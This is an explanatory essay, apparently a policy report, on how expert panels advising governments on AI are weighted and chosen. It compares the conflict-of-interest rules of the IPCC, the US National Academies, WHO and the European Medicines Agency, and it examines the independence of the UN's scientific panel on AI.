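A deliberate slant is much harder to catch. Imagine a panel of ten asked how likely it is that a new licensing rule would drive AI companies abroad. All ten privately think 5%. Nine of them say so, but the tenth works for a company that opposes the rule and says 95%. Here is how much he can change the result:

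| How the organisers combine the answers | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Average with equal weights | 14% |
| Average in which he has 90% of the weight | 86% |

An expert with a stake in the answer can earn 90% of the weight in Cooke's method by answering the seed questions honestly, and he has no reason to distort those answers because no policy depends on them. The method is therefore most vulnerable to the experts it weights most heavily. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring combination was one expert's answers alone.

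Organisers can make it harder for experts to mislead the panel. If the seed questions resemble the real ones and are mixed in with them, a strategic expert won't know when it is safe to lie. The panel can also discuss the reasons for any extreme answer, as IDEA requires. An expert who wants to mislead may then settle for a modest exaggeration, such as 15% instead of 5%, which attracts less attention and has less effect.

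If answers are anonymous, readers can't discount them to allow for each expert's stake. The organisers could withhold names but publish each answer with a short description of the expert, such as "employee of an AI developer". Readers could then see whether people with similar stakes gave similar answers. On a small panel, though, the description may identify the expert.

The organisers can affect the result more than any panellist, because they decide whom to invite, what to ask and which seed questions to use. Seed questions about computing would favour engineers, while questions about prices and wages would favour economists. A panel of 15 people who all work for AI companies could follow every step of IDEA or Delphi and still give a biased answer. Officials who receive the results should ask who chose the panel, who refused to join it and who paid for it.

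### Three elicitations about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a Delphi process in late 2025 to gather 272 experts' judgments on 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. With cost-effective precautions, only five stayed above 10%. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, fell from 21% to 12%.

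In this study, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy. A legislator who quoted the 10% figure as the chance of mass death would therefore be misreporting it. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test showed that some of the harms already cost more than that every year.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the data or the analysis. The researchers acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that keeping answers anonymous and reporting only totals limits the effect of any individual's interests. This is true, but averaging does not remove a slant that many panellists share. The panellists qualified by working on harms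 from AI, so many of them gain when governments take those harms seriously. The researchers also concede that the panellists had no record of accurate forecasting.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, dealt with regulation. It used a policy Delphi, which tries to bring out the full range of opinion instead of reaching a consensus. The team invited 203 experts on European AI policy in 2024 and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 different people. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The team did not send the full first-round results back to the panel, partly because there were too many, so panellists had less chance to reconsider their answers than in an ordinary Delphi study.

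Eighty per cent of those who answered opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only one participant in the second round came from a company, so the result is weak evidence of what a balanced panel would have concluded, and Ojanen and colleagues admit that the mix of people may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They think this matters less for their main finding, that the European Union's AI Act will stay useful only if authorities enforce it properly, because companies want legal certainty too. But a company can want clear rules without wanting a well-funded regulator. Eighty-four per cent of respondents said it was important to give enough resources to national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and those respondents included officials from the European Commission, which runs the AI Office.

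Respondents to the study rated separately how desirable and how likely each development was, a practice worth copying. About 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely. If experts had rated everything they wanted as likely, readers would have had good reason to suspect wishful thinking.

The most technical of these studies concerns AI-assisted cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) broke the risk down into the number of criminals, how often each attacks, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. They then used IDEA to ask experts how each figure would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates,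 with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters.

The answers show how hard such questions are, even for specialists. One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline for criminals without AI, probably because he had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how difficult a problem the AI system could solve. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities.

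The cost was so high that the nine experts covered only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware aimed at smaller businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude play five imaginary experts. When they tested this substitute on the ransomware case, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the human panel's estimate of the extra risk from AI more than ten times Claude's.

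Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. Using an AI company's product to estimate the danger of AI products also introduces a new stake, though nothing suggests that it affected these answers. Some of the researchers also have stakes because they work for Cisco and other companies that sell protection against cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but published them so that other experts could say which ones they dispute. This is a good use for an elicitation even when its total is unreliable. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) has since focused on how to evaluate panels simulated by language models.

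### The shortage of good seed questions

None of these three studies scored its experts on seed questions. Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight, explaining that no objective data connect an AI system's test results to the harm criminals do with it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against the truth a key unresolved challenge. It adds that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that answers diverge between groups of experts.

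Seed questions work best when they resemble the question policymakers want answered. In the Brexit study, the experts had to predict changes in food prices, so the facilitator tested them on past ones. An expert who understands why the price of cheese rose in one year has a good chance of understanding why it might rise in another.

There is no such record for an AI system that escapes human control. Organisers could ask experts about next year's test scores, AI companies' revenue or the number of reported AI accidents, all of which would have answers soon enough. But accuracy on these questions may not carry over to questions about catastrophe, so scoring an expert on them could give her opinion unwarranted authority.

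Answers to questions about AI also tend to be correlated, but the chi-square formula treats every wrong prediction as a separate mistake. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated related seed questions and found that a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, on subjects such as terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

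Suppose the ten seed questions in the earlier example were so correlated that they counted as only six independent ones. Using six for N in the formula raises the overconfident expert's score from 0.002 to 0.03, and the careful expert's from 0.83 to 0.91. Her weight is then about 16 times his instead of 230 times. Asking more questions of the same kind may not solve the problem. Calleo calculates that if the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them would count as no more than about 15 independent ones.

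Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing seed questions whose answers have different causes, such as how many companies complied with an earlier law, how long a regulator took to approve a product, and how much a new safety test cost.

Questions like these closely resemble some that legislators need to answer. A committee drafting a rule on reporting AI accidents could ask a panel how many companies the rule would cover and how much each would have to spend. It could test the panel by asking for the same figures for reporting rules in aviation or medicine, since those figures are in government records but few of the experts would know them by heart.

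## How the IPCC and the US National Academies handle conflicts of interest

Anyone choosing a panel of experts must decide which stakes to tolerate. Two bodies that governments have relied on for decades follow written rules for this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body through which 195 governments commission reviews of climate research from volunteer scientists. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the government, the oldest founded in 1863. Both bodies accept some experts with stakes and turn others away, but they differ in which stakes they accept and how much they tell the public.

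### Why the IPCC adopted a policy

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011. Its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035, and critics accused the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from advice to companies. Accountants from KPMG found that the fees had gone to the research institute he ran, not to him. In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council judged the IPCC successful overall but called for fundamental reform of its management, including a strict conflict-of-interest policy for leaders and authors.

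The glacier error came from poor checking, so such a policy would not have caught it. But the policy would have applied to Pachauri, because the form that IPCC leaders and authors now fill in also covers their employers' interests. In a background paper for the IPCC, the task group that drafted the policy stressed that the organisation consists largely of volunteers, which helps explain why the rules are meant to keep the paperwork light.

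### A candidate for an IPCC chapter

Suppose a government nominates an engineer as a lead author of a chapter on electricity. She advises a battery company for a fee, keeps her savings in an index fund, and has argued in newspapers that nuclear power costs too much.

The IPCC's current policy (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The engineer's opinion of nuclear power is only a bias, which the IPCC handles by choosing other authors who disagree with her. Her battery fees are a potential conflict, so she has to declare them before she starts work. She can leave out the index fund because the form exempts broad investments that she doesn't control.

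The definition includes professional interests, but the next paragraph says that a conflict exists where a person could secure "a direct and material gain". A scientist who has spent 20 years on one climate model has a professional interest in its reputation, yet may gain nothing material if a chapter praises it. The policy also does not cover interests that have expired or may arise later. For example, it covers a pending job application but not the possibility of applying.

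The engineer's form goes to the support staff of her working group, one of the teams that write the IPCC's main reports. The elected scientists who lead the group decide whether she has a conflict, and they must consult her if they have concerns. She could resolve the conflict by giving up the battery work, or she could recuse herself from any discussion or decision about batteries. She can ask a central conflict committee to review the leaders' ruling, but she must follow it in the meantime.

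If no solution works, the committee can still let her take part in exceptional circumstances, provided it finds that she offers a unique contribution and that the IPCC can manage the conflict without harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting her take part. In all other cases, the form stays confidential, and the IPCC destroys it five years after the assessment cycle ends.

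Confidentiality may encourage volunteers to be candid, and experiments suggest that public disclosure has mixed effects. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the leaders judged volunteers fairly. The conflict committee's record is not very reassuring. According to the IPCC, every member of its senior bodies submitted a form, but some committee members worried about how little information the forms contained. The committee decided to ask its own 13 elected members for more detail. In March 2013 it reviewed all 45 forms and found no conflict of interest.

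Those 13 members also belonged to the leadership whose forms they were reviewing. Each member steps aside from their own case, and two legal experts from UN agencies join the committee, but close colleagues do most of the judging. Climate science may produce few financial conflicts, or the forms may have been too vague to reveal them. A review of 45 leading AI researchers would probably find at least one.

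### Balance, comments and calibrated language

The IPCC also guards against slanted reports through its policy that author teams should include people with different perspectives and affiliations, so that no single person's bias should decide what a chapter says. Someone still has to choose which perspectives to include. A team with Hinton and LeCun would cover a wide range of opinion about extinction from AI, but both men come from the same field.

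Outside experts can also comment on the drafts. Authors have to respond, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments. An official who hears that the authors ignored an objection can look up their reply. Goldman's novice needs written replies like these to compare two experts, although some of the IPCC's are only a few words long and few people will read thousands of them.

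The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects the quality and agreement of the evidence. The InterAcademy Council had complained that some authors expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. David Budescu and colleagues later found in experiments that readers still took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. A congressional committee could ask witnesses on AI to use the same likelihood terms, with the numbers attached.

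### When governments approve the text

Governments approve each IPCC *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of a report that most officials read. Their delegates meet the authors for about a week and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. Governments do not edit the full report, which runs to thousands of pages, and the authors can refuse a change to the summary that contradicts it.

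Critics think this allows politicians to censor scientists. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead a chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report, complained that governments would approve his section of the summary only after the authors had deleted almost 75% of the text. Many of the delegates had negotiated the agreements that the section assessed, which Stavins called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. The IPCC's policy covers its leaders, authors, review editors and support staff, but not the government delegates. Under the policy, authors should avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped to write it.

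Defenders reply that governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. Delegates can also point out sentences that a non-specialist would misread. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved versions and found that summaries generally got longer during government review and approval. So heavy cuts like those to Stavins's section are not typical. The material that governments removed in 2014 stayed in the full report.

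Authors can block false statements but can't force governments to keep true ones, so approval protects readers better against errors than against omissions. An official can rely on the science in an approved summary, but should check the chapters before assuming that an omitted finding was unimportant.

People in other fields have taken an interest in these procedures. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) used interviews, surveys of authors and observation of approval meetings to advise on how to design a panel on antimicrobial resistance.

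### The law behind the National Academies

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to make the government's outside advisers work more openly. In 1997, a court ruled that the law also covered committees of the National Academies. The Academies feared losing their independence if federal officials had to supervise these committees. Congress responded with the *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997*, which gave the Academies their own rules.

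The National Academies must publish the names and short biographies of proposed committee members, allow public comment, and hold most information-gathering meetings in public, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997), as published by the Office of Research Integrity, requires the Academies to make their "best efforts" to avoid members with relevant conflicts. It allows an exception if a conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it promptly and publicly. Federal agencies may use a committee's advice only if the Academies followed these rules and the committee worked free of government control.

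The law leaves the National Academies to decide when a conflict is unavoidable. Their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest*, adopted in 2003, applied the same approach to most committees writing reports for sponsors, including those the law did not cover.

### A candidate for a National Academies committee

The National Academies' 2003 policy, quoted in *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010), defined a conflict of interest in almost the same words the IPCC later used. The definition covered any "financial or other interest" that could impair a member's objectivity. The Academies' current *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, disqualifies people only for financial conflicts but describes those conflicts in much more detail.

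Suppose the Academies want a professor of machine learning to join a committee on how the government should test AI systems. Here is how the form would treat various facts about her, assuming the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the finances of AI companies:

| Fact about the professor | Consequence |
|---|---|
| She owns $20,000 of shares in an AI company | Disqualifies her |
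| She owns $14,000 of shares in the company | None |
| She has $20,000 in a diversified fund | None |
| The company pays her $500 a year for advice | Disqualifies her |
| The company gave her a research grant on merit, with no restrictions | None |
| She left a job at the company three years ago | Public disclosure |
| She wrote an article calling for AI licences | Public disclosure |

Her husband's shares also count. Having an adult daughter who runs an AI company would not disqualify the professor, but she would have to disclose it.

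The $15,000 threshold applies to each asset separately, so someone with $14,000 in each of five AI companies would pass if reviewers read the form literally. Payments have no minimum threshold. The exemption for merit-based grants is a more serious gap, because it covers grants from a company that funds researchers whose methods already suit it.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised an earlier version of these rules (POGO, 2021). It wanted readers to be able to find conflicts without searching "far and wide", and the Academies to justify every exception in public. It also objected that only current ties could disqualify someone. It argued that a past relationship with any affected organisation should disqualify them too, because a person who once took a company's money may hope to do so again.

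A rule that strict would help keep out people who move back and forth between industry and advisory work, but in AI it would also exclude former insiders who now criticise the industry, such as Hinton and Kokotajlo. The Academies' present approach seems better for such people, because they can serve and the public can see where they used to work.

If the professor's answers raise no problem, the Academies publish her name on a provisional list and invite comments. Commenters can object to one person's finances or to the balance of the whole committee. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected to the balance of a committee on the need for monkeys and other primates in research. Ten of the 13 provisional members had used animals in their work. Three had expertise in alternatives to animals, and two of those three also used animals. A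 researcher who owns no relevant shares may still have built a career on animal experiments, but the Academies treat that as a matter of balance rather than a conflict of interest.

At their first meeting, committee members discuss their interests and views in closed session. The National Academies give the committee final approval only after this discussion, and they investigate any issues that members or the public have raised. The professor's colleagues can then allow for her opinions when she speaks. The public cannot hear the discussion, but under the current rules people can read about her past jobs and her article on licensing.

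The National Academies treat their standing oversight boards differently from their study committees. The boards supervise programmes and seldom affect anyone's finances directly, so the *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lets a member with a conflict stay on the board and recuse herself from decisions the conflict affects. Recusal would be harder on a study committee, where one conclusion often depends on another.

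### The "unavoidable" exception

The Academies can appoint someone with a disqualifying conflict if they conclude that they need that person's expertise and can't get it elsewhere. They declared three such conflicts in *Options for a National Plan for Smart Manufacturing* (2024). One committee member was Blake Moret, chief executive of Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial automation. Another ran a small robotics company, and the third helped govern a manufacturing institute that the Department of Energy sponsors.

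For each of them, the Academies reported that they "could not find another available individual with the equivalent experience and expertise". They did not say how many people they had considered. They had also decided that the committee needed someone currently leading a small business that develops smart manufacturing tools. Anyone who met that requirement would have a conflict, though a retired executive might have known almost as much.

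Company employees have also served on committees dealing with AI or medical technology. The National Academies' *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023) declared four unavoidable conflicts, including those of IBM's global science leader for AI in healthcare and an executive at Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent. It justified all four appointments in one general paragraph that used nearly the same words as the manufacturing report.

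The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) declared an unavoidable conflict of interest in an appendix. Most of the committee's ten members were academics, but others came from Microsoft, J.P. Morgan and the payroll company ADP. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Arvind Narayanan, who usually disagree about how fast AI will change society, both reviewed the draft. Unlike the IPCC, the Academies keep reviewers' comments confidential, so an official can't see what either man objected to or how the committee responded.

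A second AI committee included employees of IBM and Microsoft, but the member list in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) doesn't mention an unavoidable conflict. The committee's task was to propose a research agenda, which may have seemed too general to affect either company's finances "directly and predictably". That test gives the Academies a lot of discretion, because most advice about a whole technology affects companies indirectly. Open Philanthropy paid for the study. The Academies require committees to be independent of sponsors, but a funder can still influence which questions committees study.

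Earlier exceptions were similar. The committee behind the National Academies' *Making Medicines Affordable* (2018) had members with ties to drug and insurance companies. The National Academies' *Redesigning the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) disclosed that one member advised a weight management company and owned shares in it. These examples show that the Academies make exceptions even on subjects where many people without company ties have relevant knowledge. A few examples can't show how common exceptions are, because the Academies appoint thousands of experts every year.

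### Undisclosed ties and donations

Exceptions are at least public. The Academies' worst disputes have concerned ties that readers did not know about.

In 2006 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined 21 Academies committees with 320 members in total. It found that 56 of the members, or 18%, had a direct financial tie to a company or industry relevant to their committee's topic. The group counted ties from the previous five years, as many journals did, but the Academies' rules concerned current conflicts, so some of the 56 may have complied with them.

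Nineteen people sat on the panel for the National Academies' 2011 report on chronic pain. In 2014, journalists at the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and MedPage Today found that nine of them had current or recent connections to makers of narcotic painkillers, according to BioEdge. The Academies said they fully stood behind the report.

In the best-known study of the Academies' conflicts, published in 2017, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab looked at the committee that wrote a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. According to the report, none of the committee's 20 members had financial ties to the industry, but Krimsky and Schwab found undisclosed ties for six of them. These included patents, shares, company research funding and paid consulting, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, who agreed that the members should have disclosed them. Krimsky and Schwab also criticised the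 Academies for taking donations from biotechnology companies.

The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that it was unfair to judge the committee by someone else's definition of a conflict. This was a reasonable answer to the charge that members had broken the rules, but it did little for readers who wanted to know about the patents. Schwab had his own stake, since he had worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against genetically engineered crops. But his motives matter little here because anyone could check the ties he reported. Neither he nor Krimsky showed that those ties had changed the report's conclusions.

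The Academies began reviewing their policy that year. The Chronicle of Higher Education described the review as a response to complaints about the pain and crop reports, but an Academies spokesman told reporters it was routine. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that two changes took effect at once. The Academies would print members' conflicts in the reports themselves and hold staff to the same rules as members.

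Neither change dealt with donations to the institution. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that the Academies had accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, some of whom owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The Academies were advising the government on pain and opioids during much of the same period. A 2011 Academies report estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain, a figure that drug companies cited. A federal estimate published in 2018 was about 50 million, though the two used different definitions.

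The Academies said they had never used Sackler money for advice on opioids, and that legal restrictions prevented them from returning it. In 2024 they asked a court to let them remove the Sackler name from the fund, by then worth about $30 million, and spend the money on other things. Nobody has shown that the donations affected the pain report. But the committee's disclosure forms would not have revealed the donations even if every member had filled them in correctly, because the forms cover members' finances and not the Academies' own.

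### Two other approaches

The World Health Organization (WHO) asks experts to declare their interests before each meeting. Its staff then decide whether an expert can take part fully, must leave some discussions or can't attend. WHO also publishes the names of proposed experts in advance and tells the other participants about relevant interests. It had reason to be careful, because in 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who helped write WHO guidance on pandemic flu had received money from makers of flu drugs, and that the guidance had not mentioned it.

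The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the European Union, publishes its experts' declarations of interests online. Its restrictions on an expert depend on what the interest is, how recent it is and what the expert would be doing. An employee of a drug company can't take part in deciding whether a drug should reach the market. Someone who once advised the company may have to stay out of work on only some of its products, and only for a few years.

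| Body | Who can see an expert's interests | What happens if there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviewers only, unless the IPCC makes an exception | The author gives up the interest, recuses herself or leaves |
| WHO | Staff before the meeting, then participants and readers of the report | Staff allow full, partial or no participation |
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, online | Restrictions depend on the interest, its age and the expert's role |

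The European approach would suit AI best. It can treat an Anthropic employee with unsold shares differently from a professor who once spoke at the company for a fee, and outsiders can check whether it did. But it depends on detailed rules about drugs and companies, which would need rewriting for a field where one model may have thousands of uses.

### Exclusion versus expertise

Strict rules may exclude the people who know most. The InterAcademy Partnership, the successor to the body that reviewed the IPCC, decides case by case whether someone with a possible conflict can serve. It explains that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, any of which might look like a conflict, and that one of those positions may give a panel insight it badly needs. IAFNS's *How Experts Are Chosen to Inform Public Policy* warns that ever stricter rules could bar the most experienced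 nutrition scientists. IAFNS receives money from food companies, which would benefit from looser rules, but its warning could still be correct.

A strict conflict-of-interest rule does more harm when it leaves few qualified people to choose from. Suppose 60 people in a country thoroughly understand how companies test their most powerful AI models, and 50 of them work for an AI company or own its shares. Excluding those 50 leaves ten people for a committee of 12. But there may be 600 economists qualified to assess AI's effect on wages, and excluding 60 with company ties would do little harm. A single rule for every AI committee would be too strict for some subjects or too lax for others.

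The best evidence about the effects of excluding advisers with conflicts comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has long given waivers to some of them. In 2005 a member of Congress proposed abolishing the waivers, and the agency promised to explain them better, according to The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies*. In a 2006 paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA advisory meetings on drugs. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of advisers recused themselves. Removing the votes of conflicted advisers would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

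Excluding the conflicted advisers' votes would not have changed the advice the FDA received, but this does not establish that waivers are harmless or that the FDA would have received equally good advice without these advisers. A respected adviser may persuade several colleagues before the vote, and subtracting his vote afterwards would not remove that influence. His knowledge may also help them reach the right answer.

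A committee can use a conflicted expert's knowledge without letting her help decide its conclusions. It can question her in public as a witness or ask her to review a draft, as the Academies did with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Reviewers do not endorse the report or see the final version. In that role, Clark could explain how AI companies work without voting on what the government should do about them. If the committee also published his comments and its replies, as the IPCC does, readers could see how much influence he had.

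When a committee can only fill a role with an expert who has a conflict of interest, the appointing body should show that it looked for someone else. The Academies could publish how many people they approached, what expertise each one lacked, and why a former employee or an outside witness would not have been enough. If unavoidable conflicts repeatedly involve serving executives, the organisers should reconsider whether the committee needs a serving executive.

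## Independence in the bodies that advise governments on AI

Several bodies now advise governments on AI, and their founders usually promise independence, which can mean independence from companies or from governments. Members who are independent of companies don't rely on the industry they assess for salaries, shares or research money. Members who are independent of governments can publish findings that the officials who appointed them don't like. A body can have one kind of independence without the other, so officials need to check for both.

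The same six questions help judge each body's independence: who appoints its members, who pays for its work, what members have to declare, whom the rules exclude, who controls the text, and how readers learn about disagreements.

### How the UN chose its panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership of these bodies. Governments created it by consensus in August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It must publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and present it at a new UN meeting on AI governance.

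More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel through an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay, excluded UN employees, and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, but it did not exclude people who work for AI companies or governments.

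Guterres put forward exactly as many names as there were places, so he and the three UN bodies made most of the real choice. The selection criteria were public, but "outstanding expertise" and a balance of regions and sexes could have justified many different lists. The Inquirer reported that the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The US also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. It has a stake in the panel, because the leading AI companies are mostly American and a respected UN panel could encourage other countries to regulate them. Its complaint about transparency is fair despite that stake.

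The founding resolution of the UN's AI panel said little about how the panel should work. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. In the IPCC, member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write such rules themselves, while also producing a first report within about four months of the panel's first meeting.

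### Members with ties to companies and governments

Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The National Academies would probably disqualify all four from a committee whose advice could directly affect those companies, unless the Academies declared the conflicts unavoidable.

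Counting only the employees of big companies misses other people with a stake in AI, such as founders. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm. A founder's wealth may depend more on AI policy than a salaried researcher's does.

Some members have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, works for Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. During the appointment debate, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent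 International Scientific Panel*.

Members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their employers or take formal instructions from them. But they will still want to keep their jobs, which could make a researcher at Meta or Sberbank reluctant to help write a finding that is awkward for the company.

Such ties can make a member's statements harder to judge. A former Anthropic employee warned that AI developers thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Asked about such statements at an event in New York in September 2026, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Her employer gains if the public stays calm, so her reply alone is weak evidence that the warnings are overblown.

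Maria Ressa, a journalist and co-chair of the panel, made a similar point, and she does not work for an AI company. The other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, wanted people to separate what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. His call for restraint is the most informative of the three because he thinks AI could end humanity, so readers might have expected him to defend the alarm.

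### Who controls the text

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the panel. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding its administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such role. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

The richer countries largely won. UN officials say the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Delegates therefore cannot cut the panel's text the way delegates to the IPCC cut Robert Stavins's section of its summary.

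An earlier proposal from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative was nearly the opposite in design. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended a main committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to companies or governments, but they also wanted a council of 40 states to approve its report.

| Question | Oxford proposal | Panel that the UN created |
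|---|---|---|
| Can company employees be members? | Only in working groups, with at most three in each | Yes |
| Can government employees be members? | Not of the main committee | Yes |
| Can governments change the report? | Yes, if two-thirds of the council agree | No |
| How do readers learn about dissent? | The report covers all credible positions, and any state on the council can add a footnote | The first report notes that "no member endorses every point" |

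Under the Oxford plan, 27 of the 40 states could have rewritten a sentence about the dangers of AI even if every expert objected. Morse and colleagues accepted this because they thought governments would take more notice of a report they had approved themselves. They also argued that a two-thirds vote would be quicker than the IPCC's consensus rule, under which a single country can hold up a text. The plan's experts would have been unusually independent of companies. By contrast, company employees help to write the UN panel's report, but governments can't edit it.

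Oweke warns that keeping governments at a distance may lead officials to ignore findings that don't address their political circumstances. He negotiated for the countries that wanted closer links, so he may be inclined to see this risk. Yet defenders of the IPCC's approval process make much the same argument.

Governments were also wary of the UN itself. Its agencies compete for shrinking donations, and Oweke says some give advice that serves their own interests. Member states therefore wanted the panel's support staff to come from a group of agencies instead of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office and its head, Amandeep Gill, ended up coordinating the staff, and two other agencies contribute people. UN officials say the staff don't direct the panel's scientific work. They can still influence it in small ways, such as suggesting outside experts or writing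 the first draft of a rule.

### Criticism of the first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden replied that the panel had not shown that it was independent.

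*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) first examined the panel's funding. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. It did not state amounts or conditions, or distinguish cash from in-kind support. These details matter because a funder that paid 5% of the costs would have little leverage over the panel, while one that paid 60% could threaten its survival by withdrawing.

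The report also included no declarations of individual members' interests. UN rules require members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but readers could not see what members had disclosed. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the missing declarations were not evidence of capture by industry. They wanted members' declarations published individually, as the European Medicines Agency does.

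Their third complaint was that the panel relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. For example, according to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, the report's box on dangerous hacking abilities cites two Anthropic pages and an article by a partner in the same Anthropic project.

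The panel would struggle to avoid such sources completely, because its task is to review existing research and companies often hold the only evidence about their newest models. It could still tell readers which claims come from developers alone. Those claims may be correct, and a company that reports its model can do harm may even be acting against its own interest. But three documents from partners in one project are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

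Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report gave more space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the harm that existing systems do, and noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. If those interests shaped the emphasis, that would be a bias that declaration forms would not reveal. Publishing the method for choosing topics would help, as would setting out competing views where members disagree. The report includes a sentence that no member endorses every point, but readers can't tell from it whether two members or 20 doubted the section on catastrophe.

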